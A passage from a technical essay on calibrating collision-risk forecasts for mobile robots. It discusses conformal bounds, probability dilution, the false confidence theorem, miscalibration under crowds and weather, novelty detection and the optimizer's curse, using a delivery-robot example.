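Engineers can bound perception errors in a similar way, as *Perceive with Confidence* (Dixit et al., 2025) does to provide statistical safety assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. For the delivery robot, a trip's score could be the largest distance by which any real pane lies outside its mapped outline. The planner would then enlarge every mapped pane by the 95th smallest score.

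A pane that is missing from the map has no outline to enlarge, so a trip with a missed pane gets an infinite score. With 99 recorded trips, the bound stays finite if no more than four have infinite scores. A fifth makes the 95th smallest score infinite, and the planner has to rule out the corridor. This is the correct result for a perception system that misses glass so often, and an average position error would hide the misses. As with an introspection model, the true positions must come from a sensor that detects the glass. Otherwise, the scores will be too low and the bound will fail without warning.

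### Robots that ask for help

A bound can be a distance, but it can also be a list of actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses such a list to decide when a language-model planner should consult a person. The planner scores several possible actions, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks for help if there are several.

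Suppose somebody tells the delivery robot to leave a parcel in "the room by the stairs", and there are two such rooms. The planner scores them 0.55 and 0.30, and a third room 0.05. On 99 earlier tasks, the engineer recorded one minus the score of the correct action, and the 95th smallest value was 0.80. The robot therefore keeps every action that scores at least 0.20, which leaves two rooms, and asks which one is meant. An overconfident planner often gives the correct action a low score. This lowers the threshold, so more actions remain and the robot asks more often. The answers make up for the planner's poor scores, as long as someone is available to give them.

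*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a robot that has to find an object, such as a bed or a chair, in a home it has never entered. A vision-language model, GPT-5 nano, scores the directions the robot could take. The robot discards those that score below a threshold and takes the highest-scoring one left. If none remain, it turns back and takes a direction it has not yet tried.

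The researchers set the threshold with 500 simulated searches. In each search, they compared the paths that led to the object, chose the one whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score, and scored the whole search as one minus that step's score. If the lowest-scoring step on a path is above the threshold, every other step is too. In simulation, the threshold was 0.06, which removes only directions that the model scores as nearly hopeless.

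| Test | Searches | Guaranteed rate | Success without threshold | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated homes, first set | 200 | 70% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Simulated homes, second set | 200 | not stated | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Two real apartments | 24 | 55% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

In the real-world test, the robot succeeded 20 times with the threshold and 16 times without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. The simulated results are more convincing, and the threshold helped more when the robot had less time. When limited to a quarter of the usual steps, the robot succeeded in 73.0% of searches with the threshold and 60.3% without it. This fits the researchers' explanation that the threshold keeps the robot from wasting steps on poor directions. But they did not report results for other thresholds, so any sensible cut-off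 that removes the worst directions might give a similar gain, even if it were set without conformal prediction.

The guarantee adds little in these tests because the robot exceeded the guaranteed success rates without any threshold. Those rates were at least 70% of searches in the first set of simulated homes and 55% in the real apartments. The guarantee also assumes that the robot carries out its movements reliably and has enough steps to try every remaining direction. It does not cover collisions. The robot avoids obstacles using a depth camera and a clearance of 5 cm, so a pane of glass that the camera does not detect would still be a hazard.

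### An average over trips

The 95% in split conformal prediction is an average over, among other things, the sets of recordings that might have been chosen. A set of 99 trips may contain unusually easy ones, and about one such set in twenty gives a bound that holds on fewer than 91% of new trips. To be 99% sure that the bound will hold on at least 95% of new trips, the engineer has to use the largest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th smallest. Chen and colleagues make a similar correction. With 500 searches and a target risk of 30%, they set the threshold as if the target were 25%.

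More recordings reduce this problem, but they do not help with the other average, which is taken over all kinds of trip. Suppose one trip in ten goes through a glass corridor, where the bound holds only 60% of the time. If it holds on 98.9% of the other trips, the overall coverage is still 95%. A robot about to enter the glass corridor is therefore relying on a 95% guarantee when the bound has only a 60% chance of holding. The binned margins that Mao and colleagues put around their safety forecasts have the same weakness within each bin.

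One response is to set a separate bound for each group of situations. The engineer sorts the recorded trips into glass corridors and other routes, then applies the ranking rule to each group. The bound for glass corridors might then be 1.1 m instead of 60 cm, and it would hold on at least 95% of trips through them. A 95% bound needs at least 19 recorded trips per group, because with fewer the rank k is higher than the number of scores. Adding three levels of light and three of crowding makes 18 groups, which need at least 342 trips in total. The robot must also be able to tell which group it is in before it sets off, and every group still contains easier and harder corridors.

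The bound can also vary with the predictor's own estimate of its error. Thumm and colleagues divide each prediction error by the network's estimated standard deviation and rank the ratios. If the chosen ratio is 3, the bound is 30 cm where the estimated standard deviation is 10 cm and 1.2 m where it is 40 cm. The bound therefore widens in difficult situations if the network estimates a larger error there. It may be too narrow near clear glass, because a network that mistakes the glass for open floor may estimate a small error. The guarantee still holds only on average, although the bound may fit individual cases much better.

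Aviation rules require protection in the worst combination of circumstances that designers can foresee, however improbable. Pullen and colleagues call this standard specific risk, as opposed to average risk, and argue that most users on land and at sea don't need it. By their preliminary estimate, accepting average risk could reduce the horizontal protection level of WAAS for these users from 15–20 m to 6–8 m.

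For a delivery robot, the choice between an average and a bound depends on who bears the risk. The owner of a large fleet can accept an average because safe trips make up for dangerous ones. Someone who works next to the corridor where the robot performs worst doesn't benefit from its good record elsewhere, and has reason to demand a bound that holds there.

### New trips that differ from the recorded ones

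Every conformal guarantee depends on the assumption that new trips resemble the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their real tests strain this assumption, because they set the threshold in simulated homes and used it in real apartments. The robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption, because people may walk differently from those in the recordings once the robot gives them more room. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this interaction, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses bounds that adapt as new errors come in.

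A monitor can also check for unfamiliar inputs. When the camera image of a person looks unlike the training data, Thumm and colleagues' system discards the new estimate and reuses its last prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the guarantee does not cover the reused predictions. On the test data, the monitor removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions, so most failures occurred on inputs that looked normal.

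### Choosing the failure rate

Conformal prediction guarantees whatever maximum error rate the designer chooses, and the designer may choose a high one. A 30% risk of losing the path to a chair is tolerable if the robot can search again, but a 30% risk of collision is far too high. Even a 5% bound is too loose for the glass corridor, where the robot should stop if the chance of collision reaches 1 in 10,000. The bound shows only that the chance is at most 500 in 10,000, so the actual chance could be on either side of the threshold.

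The amount of data needed grows quickly as the required failure rate falls. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 recorded trips. With exactly that many, the engineer must use the largest score, so a single infinite score rules out the corridor. The aviation requirement of 2 in 10 million would take about 5 million recorded approaches. Satellite navigation avoids collecting that much data by assuming a shape for the errors and extrapolating from their standard deviation, and it uses very wide margins because the assumption is doubtful. Thumm and colleagues reached their low accident rate by combining the chance of a miss with the much smaller chance that a miss leads to contact, which they estimated in simulation. Both methods rely on a model of the world to lower the rate by the last few factors of ten, although conformal prediction was meant to make such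 a model unnecessary.

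## Whether reliable sensor estimates add up to reliable collision forecasts

Model-based planners turn errors in position into a chance of collision by combining separate estimates of where the robot is, where the obstacles are and how people will move. Collisions are rare, but engineers can check each estimate thousands of times per trip and reuse the estimates on a new route. Researchers who fit forecasts to recorded outcomes, as Mao and colleagues did for cars, can reply that combining the estimates adds assumptions that checking each one separately doesn't test. Only the outcome reflects all the ways those assumptions can fail. Errors may persist from one moment to the next, the planner may have the robot's outline wrong, and people may react to the robot.

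### From one step to a whole trip

Suppose the delivery robot replans 20 times a second, so a 50-second trip has 1,000 steps. Its planner puts the chance of a collision at 0.1% for every step, and long records confirm that the robot is touching something in 0.1% of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one collision during the trip is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

But the collisions may all happen on the same few trips, for example because a misplaced wall on the map makes the robot scrape along the real wall from start to finish. Then only 0.1% of trips include a collision. Or every trip could include exactly one step in contact, which also averages 0.1% per step. The step-by-step forecasts are equally well calibrated in all three cases, although the risk of a collision per trip ranges from 0.1% to 100%.

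Real sensor errors usually last for a while. If a bad reading affects two seconds of driving, or 40 steps, the trip contains 25 separate chances to fail and the risk is about 2.5%. A planner can estimate this risk correctly by simulating whole trips if its model includes how long errors last. Engineers can measure that from recorded drives, so the model-based approach can still work when errors are dependent over time. However, they have to check the duration of errors as well as their size, and tests of a filter's average squared error do not measure duration.

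Choosing the route that looks safest can also bias the collision forecast. Suppose ten routes each carry a 2% risk, but estimation errors make five look like 1% and five like 3%. The estimates are right on average, but the planner always picks a route estimated at 1%, so the robot collides twice as often as forecast.

### Probability dilution

Greater uncertainty about where things are can lower the computed risk, an effect known as probability dilution. Suppose the robot expects to pass a post at a separation of 2 m, and it will collide if the true separation is less than 0.5 m on either side. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the planner computes

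P(collision) = Φ((0.5 − 2) / σ) − Φ((−0.5 − 2) / σ)

The calculated collision probability is 0.13% when the error spread σ is 0.5 m, because the post would have to be three standard deviations closer than it seems. The probability rises to 12% at a spread of 2 m, but falls to 2% at 20 m, because the post could be almost anywhere within 40 m and the collision zone is only 1 m wide. A chance constraint of 5% would therefore reject the path at a spread of 2 m and accept it at 20 m, even though the post's position is much less certain at 20 m.

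The probability peaks when the spread roughly equals the estimated separation. A strict limit makes dilution less of a problem, at least in one dimension. In this example, the spread would have to reach 4 km before the probability fell to 1 in 10,000. In two dimensions, the probability falls with the square of the spread. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 m of each other, and the best estimate has them passing through the same point. Their computed collision probability is still below 1 in 10,000 once the spread exceeds about 700 m in each direction.

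Satellite operators face this problem. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* that operators recompute the collision probability as new tracking data arrive, and that some compare it with thresholds such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 to decide whether to move a satellite. Poor tracking can therefore make a dangerous approach look safe.

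### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), Balch, Martin and Ferson argue that dilution is a special case of a wider problem, in which a method regularly gives high probability to something false. Their theorem, as Martin restates it in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019), covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, if the distribution has a bounded and continuous density. For any true value of that quantity, any confidence below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false proposition to which the method gives at least that confidence at least that often.

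The proof uses the fact that a small enough region always receives little probability. Suppose the post's true separation is 0.3 m and the error spread is 0.5 m. The proposition "the separation differs from 0.3 m by more than 0.1 mm" is false, but the method assigns it more than 99.9% probability whatever the sensor reads.

That proposition is of no use in planning a route. Martin accepts that some of the affected propositions are trivial, and the theorem does not identify the ones that matter, so it doesn't show that any particular planner's collision forecasts are wrong. Calculations for satellites provide the evidence that "there will be no collision" is one of the affected propositions. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites barely on a collision course, with a true distance of 1.99 and a collision at anything below 2.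 They generated 100,000 noisy measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the standard calculation gave a higher probability that the satellites would miss.

A calibrated forecaster can still show false confidence. For example, the program that always prints "1%" gave a 99% chance of safety before every trip that ended in a collision. Balch and colleagues want protection on those trips.

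### Blaming the prior

Many Bayesian statisticians would blame the prior, the probabilities assumed before any measurement. The standard satellite calculation uses a flat prior, which makes the other object equally likely to pass anywhere on an infinite plane. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that this amounts to believing the object will pass infinitely far away. A poor measurement does little to change that belief. They don't regard dilution as a paradox, because the computed probability moves towards 0 or 1 as measurements improve, as an estimate should. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, finds more generally in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that priors meant to carry no information tend to produce conclusions that are too strong, and that more informative priors give weaker, more plausible ones.

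A robot indoors often has a better prior. Suppose a person is equally likely to be standing anywhere across a corridor 6 m wide, and a robot driving down the middle will hit anyone within 0.8 m of its path. Before any measurement, the chance of a collision is 1.6 / 6, or about 27%. If the planner starts from this figure, a useless sensor leaves the risk at 27% instead of diluting it to almost zero.

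Martin agrees that a genuine prior removes the concern, but a prior that is merely wide does not. Under the model's assumptions, the probability after a measurement exceeds 100 times the prior probability in at most 1% of cases. If the prior chance of a collision is one in a million, the computed chance will therefore rarely exceed 1 in 10,000. That is correct if collisions really are so rare, but if an engineer chose the prior for convenience, the computed chance can stay low even when the danger is real.

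Some commenters on *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defend the low probability because most pairs of satellites miss each other, so someone who knows nothing about a pair should expect a miss. Another commenter adds that a person with poor information can often gain a lot by checking before acting. This works well for a robot that can slow down and take another reading. One good measurement may move a 2% risk computed from a 20 m spread to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, but it will hardly change a 2% risk computed from accurate data. The planner needs the spread as well as the probability to tell these cases apart.

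### Alternatives to the collision probability

Cunen and colleagues propose replacing the standard calculation with a confidence distribution, which is based on how measurements vary around a fixed true distance. Its confidence in a collision is the chance of measuring a separation at least as large as the observed one if the true separation were exactly at the edge of the collision zone. In one of their examples, the measured distance is 5, the noise level is 2.5 and a collision is any distance below 2. The confidence distribution gives 22%, while the standard calculation gives slightly less than 5%.

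Balch and colleagues propose the simpler check of drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and treating the approach as safe only if the regions don't overlap. Like a conformal bound, this limits how often a collision can follow a "safe" verdict but doesn't give a probability for the individual case. The table applies both remedies to the robot and the post. A negative separation means the post is on the other side.

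| Error spread | Collision probability | Confidence in a collision | 95% range for the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.13% | 0.13% | 1.0 to 3.0 m |
| 2 m | 12% | 33% | −1.9 to 5.9 m |
| 20 m | 2% | 92% | −37 to 41 m |

Both remedies become more cautious as the sensor gets worse. The range overlaps the collision zone at spreads of both 2 m and 20 m, so the planner would reject the path at either spread. But the 92% is not a probability of collision, and a planner that used it in the stopping rule p > C / L would stop far too often. With an almost useless sensor, the figure exceeds 5% on about 95% of trips, even when the post is several metres from the robot's path.

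Satellite operators have other ways to guard against dilution. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced analysts treat a high collision probability as a warning but do not treat a low one as proof of safety. Elkantassi and colleagues report that some teams use the highest probability that any level of uncertainty would give. For the post, that is 12%. A planner could use 12% whenever the spread is above 2 m, where dilution begins, and the ordinary probability below that.

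Elkantassi and colleagues recommend testing the distance between the satellites directly, and applied such tests to 76,225 NASA records of close approaches. The result depends on what the test assumes. A test that assumes the distance is safe and looks for evidence of danger avoids many false alarms but can miss collisions when uncertainty is large. For the post, a test of this kind gives 8% at a spread of 20 m, so it would raise no alarm at the usual 5% level, but a test that assumes danger would not declare the path safe either.

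### Miscalibrated estimates in a simulated crowd

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tested how errors in the underlying estimates affect a robot's collision forecasts. In simulation, the robot drove 36 m along a featureless corridor 6 m wide, at up to 1 m/s. It faced three different crowds, in which three, six or nine people crossed the corridor and the same number passed the robot.

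Twenty times a second, the planner generated 400 possible movements for the next two seconds. It estimated the collision risk at each of 40 moments by combining the error in the robot's position with people's predicted positions. It then averaged the movements, giving more weight to those with lower penalties and risks, and carried out the first step. With default settings, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs through the densest crowd. A planner that ignored the error in the robot's position succeeded in 50%, and a standard planner without these risk estimates in 48%. These results favour modelling errors in both the robot's position and the predictions of people's positions.

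The researchers then deliberately misstated the errors. To make the pedestrian predictions overconfident or underconfident, they changed the starting variance of each person's position, and in the underconfident case they also inflated the variance by 20% per step. They also changed the noise settings of the localisation program, which estimates the robot's own position. They ran every combination at least 100 times in each crowd. The last two columns of the table compare the average risk predicted for the next step with the share of steps in which the robot was too close to a person.

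| Crowd | Prediction | Localisation | Reached goal | Time | Predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Overconfident | Overconfident | 99.1% | 43.0 s | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| Sparse | Overconfident | Underconfident | 99.1% | 43.2 s | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Sparse | Underconfident | Overconfident | 99.1% | 58.4 s | 0.89% | 1.61% |
| Sparse | Underconfident | Underconfident | 98.0% | 43.2 s | 0.32% | 0.88% |
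| Medium | Overconfident | Overconfident | 99.1% | 46.4 s | 0.07% | 3.12% |
| Medium | Overconfident | Underconfident | 83.7% | 44.0 s | 0.04% | 3.57% |
| Medium | Underconfident | Overconfident | 98.8% | 62.6 s | 1.12% | 2.46% |
| Medium | Underconfident | Underconfident | 91.4% | 44.5 s | 0.67% | 3.87% |
| Dense | Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.82% |
| Dense | Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.31% |
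| Dense | Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.06% |
| Dense | Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.83% |

In the densest crowd, the robot did best when prediction was underconfident and localisation overconfident. Making localisation underconfident as well cut its success rate from 95.4% to 67.3%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%, while the observed collision rate rose and the robot drove faster. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to dilution, arguing that overstating both errors spread the probability so thinly that the risk at any one place fell below the planner's limit.

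In all twelve of the study's settings, the average predicted risk was below the observed collision rate, by a factor of between 1.8 and 133. The collision forecast was overconfident even when the estimates overstated both errors.

Part of the gap may come from how the collision area is defined. The researchers counted a collision whenever the centres of the robot and a person were less than 0.8 m apart. The planner's formula, as printed, uses a square 0.8 m wide, which extends only 0.4 m to each side of the robot. The actual collision area is about three times as large as that square, so the predicted risk could be about three times too low even with perfect sensor estimates. That would explain the smallest gaps but not the largest. Checking only the sensors would miss this kind of mistake, which a check on collisions can reveal.

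The forecasts did carry some information when prediction was underconfident. In all six of those settings, their Brier scores were slightly better than those of a constant forecast equal to the average observed rate. They were no better than the constant forecast in any of the six settings with overconfident prediction.

These scores are weak evidence about longer forecasts, because the robot moves at most 5 cm in one step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. The forecast therefore mostly depends on whether the robot is already too close to someone. The success rates don't measure safety, because a run counted as a success if the robot got within 2 m of its goal, even if it had come too close to people on the way.

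### The freezing robot

The robot took 57 to 63 seconds to complete its trip when prediction was underconfident and localisation was overconfident, compared with 43 to 47 seconds in all other settings. Serfling and colleagues identify this as the freezing robot problem. When predictions of where people will go are very uncertain, the planner rates every path as dangerous, so the robot slows down or stops. In these runs it slowed down but nearly always arrived.

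Overstated uncertainty can cause both freezing and dilution. In the example with the post, widening the spread from 0.5 m to 2 m raises the computed risk from 0.13% to 12%, which may stop the robot. Widening it further to 20 m lowers the computed risk to 2%, which may let the robot proceed.

A robot can freeze even when its predictions about people are accurate. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to planners that ignore how other people respond to the robot and how the robot can respond to them. In one of the paper's examples, a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it must commit to a fixed movement in advance, its only safe choice is to wait outside the junction. With contingency planning, it can edge forward, see whether the other driver yields, and then either turn or wait. In a driving simulator, planners without this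 ability failed at such tasks, while the paper's contingency planner did much better.

Suppose the delivery robot meets somebody in a narrow corridor, and there is a 20% chance that the person will not step aside. If the robot drives straight on regardless, the risk of collision is 20%. If it brakes when it sees that the person has not moved, and braking fails 1% of the time, the risk is 0.2%. Both figures use the same estimate of what the person will do. A model-based forecast that leaves out the robot's later decisions can therefore be a hundred times too high, however well calibrated the sensors are.

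### Whether dilution explains the failures

In the densest crowd, overstating only the localisation error did more harm than overstating both the localisation and prediction errors, which suggests that the trouble did not come from overstating both at once. With overconfident prediction, making localisation underconfident cut success from 87.7% to 47.3%, a larger fall than the one Serfling and colleagues highlight. Making prediction underconfident raised both success and predicted risk in that crowd, whichever localisation setting they used.

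The default settings fit this pattern. Success in the densest crowd was 88% to 95% with the localisation program's noise parameters at 0.001 (the overconfident setting), 78% at 0.2 (the default) and 47% to 67% at 0.4 (the underconfident setting). These parameters determine how widely the program scatters its guesses about the robot's position. Raising them may therefore have made the position estimate worse, as well as increasing the error reported to the planner. A worse position estimate makes the robot fail more often, whatever risk it computes.

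Dilution may still have contributed, since predicted risk roughly halved or fell further each time localisation became underconfident. But dilution should also have affected the robot in its most successful setting. If the program applied the 20% inflation at all 40 steps, as the printed formula indicates, the spread of each person's predicted position grew within two seconds from 22 cm to about 8.6 m, which is wider than the corridor. The reported risks cover only the first step, so they do not show how this affected the planner's choices.

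It is also unclear which limit the planner enforced. One printed rule allows a collision probability of up to 5%, while another rejects a movement only if the probability exceeds 95%. The second rule would hardly ever reject a movement, so the predicted probability falling below that limit could not explain the robot's behaviour. Dilution could still have affected the behaviour through the planner's costs, which rise in proportion to the predicted risk.

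### An experiment to settle the dispute

To isolate dilution, researchers could change only the error that the localisation program reports to the planner, for example from a quarter of the true value to 16 times that value. At each level, they would compute the risk of the same paths in identical situations. If the computed risk of a given path rises and then falls as the reported error grows, dilution is present. To test whether dilution causes the failures, they could repeat the runs with a planner that uses the peak probability once the spread passes the point where dilution begins, and check whether the success rate recovers.

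Serfling and colleagues scored the risk forecasts only in settings they had miscalibrated on purpose, so their results do not show whether calibrated estimates produce a calibrated forecast. To test this, researchers could calibrate localisation and prediction on one set of simulated trips, correct the planner's geometry, and compare its forecasts with collisions over the full length of new trips. With a thousand trips, they could measure a collision rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

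The planner should forecast collisions once by treating the steps as independent and again by replaying whole sequences of recorded errors. A third forecast should come from a model fitted directly to the outcomes of earlier trips. If replaying whole sequences gives calibrated forecasts and assuming independence does not, the main fault is ignoring dependence over time, which model-based planners can correct. If only the model fitted to outcomes is calibrated, the estimates must leave out something that matters, such as how people react to the robot.

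## Whether calibration holds in new conditions and after the agent adapts

A planner's forecasts may pass such a test in summer but be wrong by winter. Fog or a damaged lens can cause sensor errors that the test did not include. The planner may also favour routes whose risk it has underestimated. If it overestimates a route's risk, it may avoid that route and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

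### Bad weather and damaged sensors

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Confidence matched accuracy best in YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The main score, mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, fell by up to 62.9% at night. Weather may not explain the whole drop, because the clear and bad-weather images come from different collections. The night images also contain only 22 trucks, but trucks determine a quarter of the score because cars, buses, trucks and people are weighted equally.

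In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) recalibrated detectors on clean data, with a separate isotonic curve for each class of object. They then added ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as excessive brightness, to camera and lidar data without otherwise changing the scenes. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), where a detection counts as correct if it matches a real object.

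| Detector | Correction | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | Isotonic | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | Isotonic with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | Isotonic | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | Isotonic with familiarity | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Recalibration on clean data still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. The "familiarity" rows show the researchers' own method. The detector describes each object it finds with 256 numbers, and a second model learns which combinations are common among correct detections in the training data. The correction then accounts for how unusual a new object's numbers are. This removed only about a twentieth of the error that corruption had added. It worked better when the researchers trained and calibrated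 the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it cut the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

This calibration error covers only objects that the detector reports. A pedestrian it misses in the fog has no confidence score, so a detector could miss more people without its calibration getting worse. A planner's forecasts of other people's movements can also fail. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons a conformal guarantee may no longer hold.

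### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Novelty detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, so that the planner can be more careful with them. PaRCE, a method that Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, developed for a wheeled robot, measures how well a neural network can reconstruct an image. The robot's perception network classifies terrain in a simulated lunar landscape, for example as smooth ground or the edge of a crater. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains on the same images. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If only one class is plausible, the score is

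score = p × [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ) / σ − z)]

Here p is the perception network's confidence in that class, ℓ is the reconstruction error, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that error on familiar images. The designer chooses z. The bracketed term is close to 1 for familiar images and falls to one half when ℓ reaches 2μ + zσ. When several classes are plausible, the method averages the bracketed term over those classes.

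Pohland and Tomlin interpret the bracketed part as the probability that the image resembles the training data. But the formula doesn't describe what unfamiliar images look like or how often they occur, so engineers would have to check the scores against outcomes before using them in the stopping rule p > C / L. *PaRCE* (2024), a companion paper, argues that a score between 0 and 1 is easier to interpret and to combine with other sources of uncertainty.

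A second version scores regions of the image. It hides one region at a time, has a network fill in the gap from the surroundings, and compares the result with the original. The planner can then discard paths through unfamiliar regions instead of reacting to the whole image. The researchers tested each planner on 50 trips, using astronauts, a habitat and ladders that did not appear in the training images.

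| Score used | Response to a low score | Reached goal in time | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% |

The planner without a score collided often but still reached its goal on most trips, because a collision did not end the trip. With the whole-image score alone, the robot avoided most collisions but ran out of time on 90% of trips. Scoring regions largely solved the timeouts. The last four planners differed in collisions by at most four trips, which is too few to rank them.

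These results show that avoiding unfamiliar objects works when those objects are obstacles, as they all were here. The robot could also have turned away from a harmless shadow with an unusual shape. It may fail to avoid a clean pane of glass in a familiar corridor, because the autoencoder may rebuild that image perfectly.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. Suppose a perception system gets 45 of 900 familiar images wrong and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector flags all 100 unfamiliar images and no others. It catches the 40 errors on unfamiliar images but misses the 45 on familiar ones, and it raises 60 false alarms. In experiments on standard datasets, they found that very good novelty detection could give a false impression of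 safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

### Choosing the route with the lowest estimate

Even when nothing outside has changed, picking the route with the lowest estimated risk biases the forecast, and the bias depends on how widely the estimates scatter. Suppose ten routes each carry a true risk of 5%. The estimates are right on average, but independent, normally distributed errors scatter them with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

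5% − 1.54 × 2% = 1.9%

The robot therefore fails on 5% of its trips while predicting a failure rate of 1.9%. The gap grows with the number of routes, as the lowest estimate falls from an average of 3.9% with two routes to about zero with a hundred.

All the routes here are equally risky, so picking the wrong one does no harm. The harm comes when the planner decides whether to go at all. If a trip is worth making only when its risk is below 3%, the robot should cancel every trip, but the lowest estimate falls below 3% on 82% of them.

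Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the curse affects any program that picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, because the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the true cost of the best option and usually lower. More trips do not remove the bias unless they make each estimate more accurate.

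A Bayesian planner with a correct prior avoids the problem. Suppose the routes' true risks vary around a mean m with standard deviation s, and the estimates' errors have standard deviation e. If both are normally distributed, the posterior mean, the planner's best estimate of a route's risk after the measurement, is

corrected risk = m + w × (estimate − m), with w = s² / (s² + e²)

If every route has a risk of 5%, s is zero, so w is zero and every corrected estimate is 5%. If s and e are both 2 points, w is one half. The lowest of ten raw estimates then averages 0.6%, which the formula corrects to 2.8%. That matches the chosen routes' average true risk, so choosing the route with the lowest estimate lowers the average risk from 5% to 2.8%, rather than to the 0.6% first estimated.

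The correction works because it gives the average true risk of all routes with the same estimate. If the routes are independent, knowing that the other nine had higher estimates adds no information about this one's risk. But the correction is only accurate if the prior is right. If an engineer believes the true risks vary by 4 points when they actually vary by 2, w becomes 0.8 and the forecast for the chosen route is 1.5%, about half the true risk.

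Engineers can estimate s by measuring the variance of the estimates over many routes and subtracting e², an approach called empirical Bayes. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with the same bias in randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the best option or to know its value. In the route example, the correction improves the forecast but leaves the order of the routes unchanged, so the agent still chooses the same route. A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen route again and use only the new reading to decide whether to go.

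### Evidence that a cautious robot never collects

Suppose the robot tries 100 corridors once each, and each has a 5% chance of failure. On average, five trips fail. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from few trials, gives

chance of failure = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

The robot estimates a 67% chance of failure in each of the five corridors where it failed and 33% in each of the other 95. From then on it uses only those 95, and their estimates approach 5% as trips accumulate. The other five corridors are no more dangerous, but their estimates stay at 67% because the robot never enters them again.

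If a robot avoids a corridor because it overestimates its risk of failing there, it makes no new trips that could lower the estimate. A calibration test doesn't reveal the error either, because the robot has no outcomes for trips it refused to make. If it underestimates the risk, it keeps using the corridor, and its failures there raise the estimate.

A better starting estimate reduces the error. If the engineer knows that corridors typically have a 5% risk and gives that knowledge the weight of 20 trips, the estimate after one failed trip is 2/21, or 9.5%. The robot may still avoid those five corridors when another route is just as quick, and their estimates will then stay at 9.5%.

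Avoiding a hazard can also lead an agent to underestimate it. Suppose the robot swerves whenever it suspects glass, and its log records these trips as successes. An introspection model trained on the log would learn to rate such panes as harmless, and a robot relying on it would stop swerving. To prevent this, the log must record the swerve along with the outcome, and the model must predict what would have happened without the swerve. The same applies when a person steps in to prevent a collision.

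Engineers can collect the missing evidence in several ways:

- **Cheap trials.** The robot can deliberately use a corridor it would otherwise avoid. Laplace's rule needs 17 successes in a row to bring the estimate for one of the five corridors down from 67% to 10%. That means 85 trips for all five, of which about four will fail. If a failure means being stuck for 300 seconds, this costs about 21 minutes. If it means a collision, the price is probably too high. Driving slowly makes failures less harmful, but the results then describe the risk at low speed.
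- **A second sensor as teacher.** A depth camera can reveal perception errors without a crash, as it did for Rabiee and Biswas. The robot still has to get close enough to see the hazard, and the method misses any error that both sensors share.
- **Simulation.** Engineers can simulate thousands of trips through the five corridors without any physical risk, but the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the glass, the light and the people.

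Pohland and Tomlin suggest that their lunar robot should sometimes explore unfamiliar regions cautiously instead of always avoiding them, but leave open how it should decide when to explore.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

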